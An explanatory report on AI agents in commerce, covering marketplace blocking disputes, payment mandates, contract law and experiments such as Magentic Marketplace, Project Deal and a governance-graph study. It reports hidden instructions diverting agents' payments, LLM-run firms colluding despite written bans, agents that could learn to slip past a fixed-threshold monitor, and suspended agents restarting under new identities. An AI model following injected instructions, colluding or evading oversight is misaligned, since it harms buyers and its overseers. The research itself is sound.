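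Amazon also wants to control how people shop in its store. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison fits a company that builds a business on selling other people's meals better than it fits a program that does one person's shopping, which is more like a friend with a shopping list. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the Muse dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

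That relationship includes advertising. Suppose a marketplace earns €2 in commission and €1 from advertising on each of 100,000 orders. If a fifth of the orders move to agents that ignore advertisements, it loses €20,000 of its €300,000 income. Anti-hacking laws are not meant to prevent this kind of loss. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

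The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined. After the ruling, EFF wrote that large companies too often use the CFAA to "bully upstarts and innovators", and that the law worries even developers who only make tools for visiting websites in new ways. The judges were also concerned about choice, and said an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

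Asking whether a service would admit an agent that met every security condition can help separate its security motives from its commercial ones. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. This suggests that Amazon objects to more than Muse's particular faults, although the other agents could have similar ones.

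### Why a better label would not have settled it

If every site had supported Web Bot Auth in August 2025 and Comet had signed all the Assistant's requests, Amazon would have known for certain when the Assistant arrived and would have turned it away. Perplexity could then have accepted the refusal or stopped signing, which is much the same choice it faced with the user-agent string. Perplexity had a good reason not to identify the Assistant, because Amazon wanted that information in order to block it.

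A signature would have prevented Amazon from accusing Perplexity of disguising the Assistant, and it would have let Amazon block one faulty agent without guessing which visitors were using it. But both companies already knew who had built Comet, and a signature would not have settled their disagreement about whether a shop can refuse a customer's choice of software. It also would not have changed the court's reasoning about access, because the request would still have come from the user's computer.

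Developers have a reason to identify their agents when doing so gets them something, such as faster service or fewer interruptions. A service that wants agents to be labeled honestly has to treat some of the labeled agents better than it would if they posed as people.

### The options for a service

A service could admit agents on the same terms as people and limit how any account behaves, for example by capping the number of searches it can make in an hour. Customers could use whatever software they liked, and new developers wouldn't need anyone's approval. But the service would lose advertising revenue and bear the cost of any extra fraud, and it might raise prices for everyone, including people who never use an agent.

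A service can also admit only agents that sign their requests. If it accepts any valid key, small developers can join easily, but so can fraudsters. If it vets each developer, customers are better protected, but a start-up may be unable to join while larger rivals are already selling to the same customers.

A separate channel lets the service charge for access. In the advertising example, a €1 fee on each agent order would exactly replace the lost income. But if the service's own agent pays no fee, a rival has to absorb the €1 or pass it on to its users. The service also decides what agents can see in the channel, and a customer might never notice if the service left out the cheapest offers.

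Blocking all outside agents harms users and rivals more than any other option, because it takes away independent help with comparing products and leaves the service's own agent without competition. It also blocks some people by mistake. Suppose 200 of 10,000 visits come from undeclared agents, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the human visits. It blocks 180 agent visits and 98 human visits, so about 35% of the blocked visits are human. People who control their browsers with assistive software could be especially likely to be wrongly blocked. The service could instead close the accounts of customers who use agents, but those customers would then lose all access to the service.

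The grocer's web shop has little advertising to protect, so it could let any agent read its prices but require a limited token to place an order. As a buyer, the grocer is in a weaker position. If its wholesale marketplace bans outside agents, the purchasing agent can't use the marketplace even with its credentials, and somebody in the shop will have to place the orders by hand.

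## Letting agents pay and make agreements

After a supplier agrees to deal with the grocer's agent, the agent has to pay. Card systems are designed for a person to press the buy button. When an agent presses it, the supplier and the bank need other proof that the grocer agreed to the purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this proof through signed documents called mandates. *Agents of Commerce* describes the first version, which used three mandates, one of which set out the rules for a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the payment companies. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate gives permission within limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed mandate approves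 a particular purchase.

### Paying for €900 of tomatoes

Suppose the grocer wants the agent to buy tomatoes without further approval. Besides the grocer and the supplier, AP2 involves a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the grocer's card details, and the supplier's payment processor. It also needs a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the grocer what it is about to sign. This screen must run on ordinary software, because a language model could misstate the terms. The order then goes like this:

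1. On Monday the agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the approved suppliers and 30 crates of vine tomatoes, and the Payment Mandate sets a maximum of €1,000. The grocer reads both on the trusted surface and approves them with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them with the grocer's key. Both contain the agent's public key, so only this agent can use them.
2. On Tuesday the supplier signs a checkout, a statement that it will sell 30 crates of vine tomatoes for €900.
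3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Each contains a hash of the supplier's checkout, which ties it to this order.
4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which compares the €900 with the limit and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks that the order matches its offer and the grocer's permission, then asks its processor to take the payment.
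6. The processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout, takes the €900 and signs a Payment Receipt. The supplier signs a Checkout Receipt with an order number.

If the grocer is available on Tuesday, it can skip the open mandates and sign the closed ones itself after seeing the final order. A supplier that doubts whether an order fits the grocer's wishes can also ask for the grocer to review and sign it directly.

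The weekly limit is harder to express. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a budget covers a mandate's whole life and doesn't reset each week, while a "weekly" recurrence setting spaces payments a week apart. The grocer could allow payments on demand, set a budget of €5,000 and make the mandate expire after seven days. But a list of goods can cover only one order, so if the grocer wanted to place several orders under one signature, it would have to leave the goods unlisted and rely on its list of approved suppliers.

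The field for the largest payment is in cents, so €1,000 is written as 100000, but the example budget, 1000.00, appears to be in whole dollars. A developer who wrote the €5,000 budget in cents could authorise the agent to spend €500,000. Somebody also has to add up the payments, which the credential provider is well placed to do if the mandate restricts the agent to one card.

### When the wrong tomatoes arrive

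On Friday the supplier delivers 30 crates of plum tomatoes instead of vine tomatoes. The grocer has this evidence:

| Document | Who signed it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The grocer, through the trusted surface | What the agent could buy and spend |
| Checkout | The supplier | The goods and price on offer |
| Closed mandates | The agent | That the agent accepted this offer and approved the payment |
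| Checkout Receipt | The supplier | That the supplier accepted the order |
| Payment Receipt | The processor | That the payment went through |

Anyone with the documents can confirm that they belong together by recomputing the hashes. If the checkout lists vine tomatoes, the supplier sent the wrong goods. If it lists plum tomatoes and the grocer's mandate allowed either kind, the agent made a choice the grocer had authorised. If the mandate allowed only vine tomatoes and the checkout lists plum, the supplier should have rejected the order.

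None of these documents records what was in the crates, so the grocer also needs a photograph or a delivery note signed by the driver.

The grocer's bank also sees less than the grocer does. The Payment Mandate gives it the payee, the amount and a hash of the checkout, but the hash doesn't reveal what was ordered. To find that out, the bank would have to get the Checkout Mandate from the agent or the supplier, and AP2 doesn't yet define an automatic way to request it. If the agent has deleted its copy, the grocer has to get the evidence from the supplier it is complaining about. The grocer should therefore store every mandate and receipt somewhere the agent can't delete them. AP2 leaves it to others to set the rules for resolving disputes and for how long each side must keep its records.

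### Other payment protocols

AP2 protects a purchase but leaves catalogues and shopping baskets to a commerce protocol. Google designed AP2 to work with one called the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which carries both mandates. According to UCP, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

An anonymous research report, *Protocol Deep Dive*, compares AP2 with two rivals from autumn 2025. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol connects a chatbot directly to a merchant's checkout and to Stripe's payment service. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses Web Bot Auth to show a merchant which agent is calling but not what the customer authorised, so a merchant might want to use AP2 as well.

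The card industry has since started working on the customer's authorisation as well. EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, information they don't routinely share today. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are also trying to make their agent protocols work together, as McConvey reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards.

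### Making delivery the better choice

A mandate shows that the supplier promised to deliver, but the supplier may still profit by breaking that promise. Suppose that on Thursday, after a frost, another buyer offers €1,200 for the 30 crates set aside for the grocer. If the grocer has paid €900 in advance and won't sue, the supplier can keep that money and take the €1,200 too.

Commitment devices change what each side gains from keeping or breaking a promise. Escrow is one, and it returns the grocer's €900 if the tomatoes never arrive. Another is a deposit, which is the supplier's own money and which it loses if it fails to deliver. The supplier's receipts, less any lost deposit, would be:

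| Arrangement | Delivers to the grocer | Sells to the other buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | €900 | €2,100 |
| €900 in escrow | €900 | €1,200 |
| €900 in escrow and a €400 deposit | €900 | €800 |

Escrow alone protects the grocer's money, but the supplier still earns €300 more by not delivering. Any deposit above €300 makes delivery more profitable for the supplier.

That calculation assumes that whoever holds the deposit always decides correctly. Let q be the chance that the supplier loses its deposit D after failing to deliver, and e the chance that it loses the deposit even though it delivered properly. Delivering is then better if

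€900 − eD > €1,200 − qD, or D > €300 / (q − e)

If q is 80% and e is 5%, the deposit has to exceed €400. If the holder of the deposit can't tell good deliveries from bad, q equals e and no deposit is large enough. So a deposit works best when delivery is easy to verify.

The deposit also has to go to somebody. If the grocer receives it, the money helps cover a weekend's lost sales, but the grocer then gains by calling good tomatoes bad. If it goes to charity, the grocer has less reason to lie but gets no compensation.

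Interest is a small part of a deposit's cost. At 10% a year, tying up €400 for three days costs about 33 cents, but a supplier with 50 open orders would need €20,000 in cash, which is easier for a large wholesaler than for a family farm. A supplier that expects to earn more than €300 from the grocer's future orders has a reason to deliver anyway, so deposits are most useful between strangers. AP2 doesn't replace deposits, because a payment mandate can set a later payment date, but that doesn't confirm that the tomatoes arrived.

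### When a deal between programs binds their owners

A deposit covers losses only up to the amount put down. Beyond that, the grocer needs an enforceable contract, even though perhaps nobody at either business has read its terms.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person's review, and according to the official comments, artificial intelligence might one day make such programs autonomous. The act applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct.

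It offers limited help with mistakes. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program can sometimes get out of the deal if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake, but this rule doesn't cover mistakes by the person's own agent. If two businesses agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that business can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. The grocer and its suppliers could use this rule by agreeing that their agents will repeat back the quantity and price of every order. Ordinary contract law governs most other mistakes.

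The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how strictly a court may hold businesses to the agreements their programs make. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the program lost access to outside prices. Over the next few days the number of open orders fell.

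B2C2 traded on the exchange with its own program. Because the program needed at least one price to work from, its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when it found too few orders. On 19 April the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price.

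Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The court held that valid contracts were formed as soon as one program accepted the other's offer, and that Quoine had broken its own contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Quoine argued that the two customers were mistaken about the price. The majority replied that both programs had worked as designed, so the mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not the terms of the sale.

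The judges also asked whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake. Because its program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, they looked at what Boonen knew from when he wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that. They found he had added the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have set the trades aside because any reasonable person would have seen the mistake.

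The majority's test gives businesses certainty, since nobody can escape a bad trade by imagining what the traders would have said face to face. The test fits language models less well. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the question of whose state of mind counts when such a system makes the contract. For example, a supplier's agent might offer tomatoes at €3 a crate instead of €30, and the grocer's agent might write in its log that this is probably a typing error and order at once. Neither the grocer nor the agent's developer would know about the offer. If only their knowledge counted, a business could profit from obvious mistakes by leaving everything to its agent. A court could treat the log as evidence of what the grocer should have known, but *Quoine* doesn't settle this.

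The grocer's €1,000 limit would block an order at 250 times the market price, because a single €30 crate would cost €7,500. The limit wouldn't stop the agent from paying double for 15 crates, so the grocer should also have its software reject prices far from recent ones. A marketplace operator that wants the power to cancel trades should put it clearly in the contract that every trader accepts. Quoine's website warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but its user agreement called completed orders irreversible, and the court found no term that let Quoine cancel them.

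### A simulated market for tacos

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market at Microsoft to study how well agents trade. Some agents shopped on behalf of customers, and others sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. They could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

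Each customer had a fixed need, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The benefit from a purchase was

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the need met, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12, and one who pays $10 at a restaurant without live music loses $10.

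When the market showed each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

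The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10-to-30-fold advantage over later offers, although in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Taking the first of several equally good offers costs a customer nothing, so these percentages don't measure how much money the habit wastes. In a real market, though, the habit could be expensive for customers and give suppliers more reason to buy faster software than to cut prices. If one supplier offers tomatoes at €32 a crate after one second and another offers them at €29 after ten, an agent that takes the first offer pays €90 too much for 30 crates.

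The researchers also let some businesses include false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models. The shopping agents' developers have since released much stronger models, so the sizes of all these effects may have changed. Microsoft published the market's code, so the tests are easy to repeat.

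### A real market for second-hand goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for up to ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee received a budget of $100. The employees' agents then haggled on Slack without asking anyone for approval.

The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and the participants didn't know which. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. People then met to hand over the goods.

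Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, $20.05. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

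People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as perfectly fair, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. But this sample is too small to prove that the difference went unnoticed. Even if 70% of people in general preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time.

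Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. That conflicts somewhat with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents did. The advantage of stronger models has more support, since Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model size in 2025. However, Project Deal's traders were all colleagues who had volunteered, and one asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as a haggler, so their agents were probably more polite than a wholesaler's would be.

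### What fixed preferences leave out

Because Bansal and colleagues decided what every customer wanted, they could calculate the best possible result and measure how far each agent fell short of it. They could also change the search tool while keeping the same customers. Nobody can do either in a real market, where buyers' preferences are hidden. The participants in Project Deal had real preferences, but Anthropic had to infer their satisfaction from surveys and couldn't determine which trades would have been best.

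Fixed preferences are good for finding faults, because an agent that picks badly when given the customer's exact needs is unlikely to do better with a customer who says "get me something nice". Fixed preferences are much less useful for predicting the size of the losses. A restaurant without live music is worthless in the simulation, but most hungry people would still eat there, and the grocer would gladly take 28 crates instead of 30. Real customers also change their minds when they see what is available.

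The simulated traders didn't learn from past deals either. In a lasting market, sellers would learn that speed wins and reply faster, which could worsen the first-offer problem, though buyers might learn that waiting saves money, which could ease it. We can't tell from the simulation which would happen first. Its main score also counts only the customers' benefit, so a price cut that put half the restaurants out of business would count as an improvement until customers had too few places left to eat.

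The results are therefore more convincing as warnings than as forecasts. An operator could test new market rules in simulation, drop any that fail even there, and try the rest with a few real traders.

### Bargaining against a stronger model

In Project Deal, a stronger model saved buyers 12% on average. The same saving on the grocer's €5,000 weekly budget would be €600. One experiment among colleagues can't establish that figure for the grocery trade, where many prices come from fixed lists. But it suggests why a large buyer might pay for the best model available, and why a small shop using a cheaper one might not realise how much extra it is paying for its goods, since it never sees the prices a better agent would have got.

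A marketplace operator could reduce the advantage of stronger models by replacing haggling with posted prices. A stronger model would then gain less from arguing well, although it may still be better at finding bargains. Buyers with unusual needs would lose the chance to negotiate, and a large supplier could still post high prices.

Sealed offers preserve more of the competition between sellers. The operator collects offers for a set time, such as ten minutes, then shows them to the buyer all at once in random order, so no seller gains by answering first. If the goods are the same, a simple program can rank the offers by price. The grocer can do this itself by telling its software to wait for three offers before buying. A ten-minute wait makes little difference to an order of tomatoes for Friday, but it would be too long for goods whose prices change by the second.

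The operator could also show each trader how its prices compare with recent deals for the same goods. That would reveal the disadvantage that Project Deal's participants missed, but it could also help sellers coordinate to keep prices high. Publishing which model each trader uses seems worse, because stronger agents could then identify the weaker ones.

Or the operator could offer every trader a good agent at a modest price. The agent would need to work for the trader, not the marketplace, and traders may doubt that it does if the operator earns a commission on every sale. An operator that sells better agents as a premium service has even less reason to narrow the gap. Traders could ask the operator to have an outsider compare the prices that similar businesses pay with different agents, and to publish the results.

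## Setting rules for the group and enforcing them

The operator of the grocer's wholesale marketplace can get agents to follow a rule in two ways. It can build the marketplace so that agents cannot break the rule, which researchers call regimentation. Or it can leave the rule breakable, watch for breaches and punish them, which researchers call enforcement. A norm is a breakable rule about what an agent must, may or must not do.

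The grocer's €1,000 limit works by regimentation, because software outside the agent rejects any larger order. A ban on price-fixing can't be enforced this way, because two suppliers who secretly agreed to charge €55 a crate send the same offers as two who each arrived at €55 alone. A filter can't block one pair without blocking the other.

### Making a breach impossible

Regimentation works best when software can check everything that matters before the action happens. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a shared library that notifies agents of new material on topics they follow. Some contributors forbid uses of their material such as marketing or training AI. In a test with 1,000 passages and 50 simulated agents, the library sent 158 notifications without a filter for these conditions, and 78 of them broke a contributor's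 conditions. With the filter, it sent only the 80 permitted notifications.

The filter relies on what each agent declares about itself. A marketing agent that claimed to be doing science would receive material closed to marketers. Johnson leaves false declarations to audits and reputation systems, so this hard rule depends on a norm of honesty that agents can break.

Regimentation also allows no exceptions. If the grocer's fridge fails and the shop needs €1,300 of fresh stock from one supplier, the limit blocks the order even though it is sensible. Under a norm, the agent could place the order and the grocer could judge it afterwards. A hard limit is therefore better for preventing harm that nobody can undo and for enforcing rules that rarely need exceptions.

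### Roles, scenes and permitted moves

In the early 2000s Marc Esteva, Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and others in Barcelona developed electronic institutions, software that does for agents roughly what an auction house does for traders. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) gives a full specification and uses a Spanish fish market as its main example. Agents take on roles, such as buyer or auctioneer, and meet in scenes, each with its own rules about who may send which message and when. A network connects the scenes and determines which ones an agent may enter next.

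Suppose the grocer's agent wants a box of hake:

1. In the registration scene it asks to be a buyer, and the software admits it with €1,000 of credit.
2. It moves to the auction scene, which is open only to registered buyers.
3. A rival has bid €30. The software refuses the agent's bid of €28, because each bid must be higher than the last, but accepts €32.
4. The auctioneer declares the box sold. The software reduces the agent's credit to €968 and lets it into the payment scene.

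A2A would check that each of these messages was well formed. The electronic institution also checks that the sender has the right role and is speaking at the right moment, and it records what the message changes. It doesn't look inside the agents. As d'Inverno and colleagues explain, its software can only filter the actions agents attempt, so the agents can come from any developer.

Designers can also check the rules for faults before any agent arrives. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2004) worked on automating this in *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*. For example, buyers could not follow a rule to inspect the fish before paying if they could reach the inspection scene only through the payment scene.

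But the software filters only what happens in its scenes. If two buyers agree by telephone not to bid against each other, each still sends only valid messages, and the fisherman gets a poor price. The marketplace needs a way to enforce a norm against such agreements.

### Ostrom's principles, written for software

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere manage common-pool resources, such as pastures and irrigation water, where what one person takes is unavailable to others. She found that many communities had managed these resources themselves successfully for a long time, although many economists expected them to ruin the resource unless someone privatised it or a government took control. In 1990 she set out eight principles that the lasting communities tended to share. The wholesaler's lettuce during the frost scare is also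 a common-pool resource, so the forty grocers could apply her principles.

| Principle | In the lettuce shortage |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only the forty registered grocers may order from this stock |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | A cap applies when lettuce is scarce and lapses when it isn't |
| 3. People affected by the rules help to change them | The grocers vote on how to ration |
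| 4. Monitors who answer to the users | A person the grocers appoint checks the orders |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | First a warning, then a week's exclusion, then expulsion |
| 6. Fast, cheap ways to settle disputes | A grocer can challenge a warning the same day |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise | Officials don't overrule the grocers' scheme |
| 8. Larger systems made of smaller ones | Local groups divide up a regional stock |

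Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned the first six principles into rules for software agents using the event calculus, a logic for working out how each event changes what is true. A gatekeeper admits members, a monitor reports those who take too much, and a head counts votes, shares out the resource and imposes sanctions. The rules distinguish between what an agent can physically do, what it is permitted to do, and what it has the power to make official. For example, any agent can take more than its share, but only the head can impose a valid sanction.

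Tests of the rules used simulated groups of 100 members and 20 outsiders, with 100 trials of each set-up. Each round, members voted on whether to serve requests in order or ration everyone equally, the same choice the wholesaler faced in the lettuce shortage.

With only the first three principles in place, every group lasted to the end when all its members were honest. When half the members sometimes took up to 20% more than their share and others made honest mistakes, four-fifths of the groups used up the resource before round 140. Adding a monitor and expelling members for a first offence saved nearly all the groups, but it drove out far more than 50 members, so many of them must only have made mistakes. Graduated sanctions kept many more members in, and no group used up the resource. Appeals kept in a few more, but a few groups then collapsed because some cheats won their appeals.

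Monitoring could also ruin a group. Checking ten members a round used 500 units, about a ninth of the 4,500 that members typically requested when supplies were plentiful. When all the members were honest, this much monitoring exhausted the resource before round 150 in every trial. When half of them cheated, it saved about 70% of the groups, while checking one member a round saved none.

Pitt and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution, since honest groups did best without any monitoring and a few groups failed with all six principles in force. The simulation also made enforcement easier than it would be in practice, because the monitor never made a mistake and the researchers had programmed cheats to consider reforming after a sanction. The more useful finding is that the right amount of monitoring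 depends on how many members cheat, which an operator will seldom know at the start.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose two suppliers sell identical tomatoes on the marketplace. The price per crate in euros is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of crates they sell each round, and each crate costs them €10.

If the suppliers compete, each chooses its best quantity given what the other sells. That quantity is (90 − q)/2 when the other sells q crates, so both are doing this only when each sells 30. The price is then €40, and each earns 30 × €30 = €900.

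If the suppliers collude, they do best by selling 45 crates in total, or 22.5 each. The price rises to €55, and each earns 22.5 × €45 = €1,012.50. Collusion brings each supplier an extra €112.50 a round. Buyers lose €787.50 between them because they pay more per crate and buy fewer crates.

The suppliers may not need to talk to collude. If one of them stops colluding and sells 33.75 crates, it earns about €1,139 that round, or €127 more than by colluding. But if the other responds by competing from then on, the first earns €112.50 less than by colluding in every later round, and is worse off overall after two of them. An agent that learns from past rounds could discover that undercutting lowers its total profit.

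Now suppose the operator has a 20% chance of detecting collusion in any round and fines each colluder F. Collusion stops paying when

0.2 × F > €112.50, or F > €562.50

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for deterring collusion as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that evidence leads to a sanction, S is the sanction's cost to the firm, and Δπ is the gain from colluding. Better detection therefore allows smaller fines. If p is 40%, the fine must exceed €281.25, but if p is 5%, it must exceed €2,250, which is more than two rounds' profit.

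Mistakes raise the minimum fine, as they raised the supplier's deposit. If honest suppliers face a 5% chance of a wrongful fine, only the 15-point difference between that and the 20% chance of catching collusion discourages it, so the fine has to exceed €750. Delay also raises the minimum, because an operator that checks only once every ten rounds, with the same 20% chance of success, needs a fine above €5,625 to outweigh ten rounds' gains.

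### Written rules against fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether sanctions work on language models. Each simulated market had two firms selling two products, and a model chose how much of each product its firm would make. The models were told to maximise long-run profit. They could see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes, but they couldn't message each other. In a 2024 study by Lin and others, models in a similar setup had divided the market, with each firm largely leaving one product to the other.

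The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt banned collusion and market division and warned that someone might be monitoring its decisions, but no penalty ever followed. The third used a public governance graph.

The graph lists the states a firm can be in and every permitted move between them. A firm starts as active, can move to warned, fined and suspended, and can work its way back to good standing. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), explains that the graph is public data kept outside the agents. The system published the graph before the first round, along with a hash that would reveal any later change. A program called the Oracle then compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds, and another called the Controller carried out and logged the moves that the graph allowed.

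Warnings carried no fine. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and suspended firms could not sell anything for a set period. Two rounds without a violation earned a credit that could reduce a later fine. In the tomato example, a 35% fine would take about €354 from a colluder, which is too little to deter collusion when the chance of detection is 20%. A 75% fine would take about €759, which is enough.

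Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive outcome.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
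| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

No rules and the written ban differed by five severe runs out of 90, which could easily be chance. The ban's effect also varied by model. Average scores fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when two Grok firms faced each other, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms used GPT-5 Mini. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The most likely reason the ban did so little is that each prompt also told the firm to maximise profit, and breaking the ban cost it nothing because S was zero in the condition above. Under the governance graph, collusion reduced the profit that the firm was trying to increase.

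The fines may not have caused all of the improvement in this experiment. Under the governance graph, firms also received a notice every round that listed what the system was monitoring, included advice to "diversify across commodities" and gave their count of clean rounds. Firms under the written ban received no such feedback. Testing a further regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed.

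The threat of punishment was not enough on its own. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid more than $3,000 in fines and still hadn't completed any of the clean rounds that counted towards relief.

### Would it work in a real market?

The strongest reason for doubt is that the Oracle and the final score used the same two measures of collusion, specialisation and concentration. Firms that learned to avoid detection by the Oracle would therefore have scored better even if buyers were no better off.

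The two tomato suppliers could collude without affecting either measure. Whether they compete at 30 crates each or collude at 22.5, each has half the market. The concentration index, which adds the squares of the market shares, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in both cases. If they colluded in the same way on a second product, neither would specialise, yet buyers would pay €55 instead of €40. Total profits in the experiment fell by 16% under the governance graph, but fines account for part of that, so we can't infer from it how far prices came down. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

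A real operator would also find it harder to set the thresholds. The researchers knew every firm's costs and the exact demand, so they could calculate what a competitive market would look like. On the grocer's marketplace, suppliers keep their costs private, and demand changes with the weather. A threshold for specialisation could also flag a dairy as a colluder, when it sells only milk because it keeps cows.

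The market in the experiment was also small and simple, with two firms that couldn't talk to each other and no way for new firms to enter. Collusion is often harder to sustain in larger groups, but private messages could make it easier to coordinate. OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models since the experiment, and these might follow a written ban more reliably or be better at finding loopholes in the graph.

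The result is good evidence that a written ban may not be enough for agents told to maximise profit, but weaker evidence that this particular graph would protect buyers. An operator could test the graph by adding firms, letting them exchange messages and judging the outcome by the prices buyers pay, which the Oracle didn't monitor. The operator would also need the power to collect fines, which it has on its own marketplace but nobody has on the open web.

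### Agents that can start again

Suppose the operator catches a supplier's agent colluding and suspends it. The supplier deletes that instance and starts another with a new name and no record. If restarting costs €2, a punishment aimed only at the agent costs the supplier at most €2. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost of colluding is 40 cents, compared with a gain of €112.50.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem for people on the early internet. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

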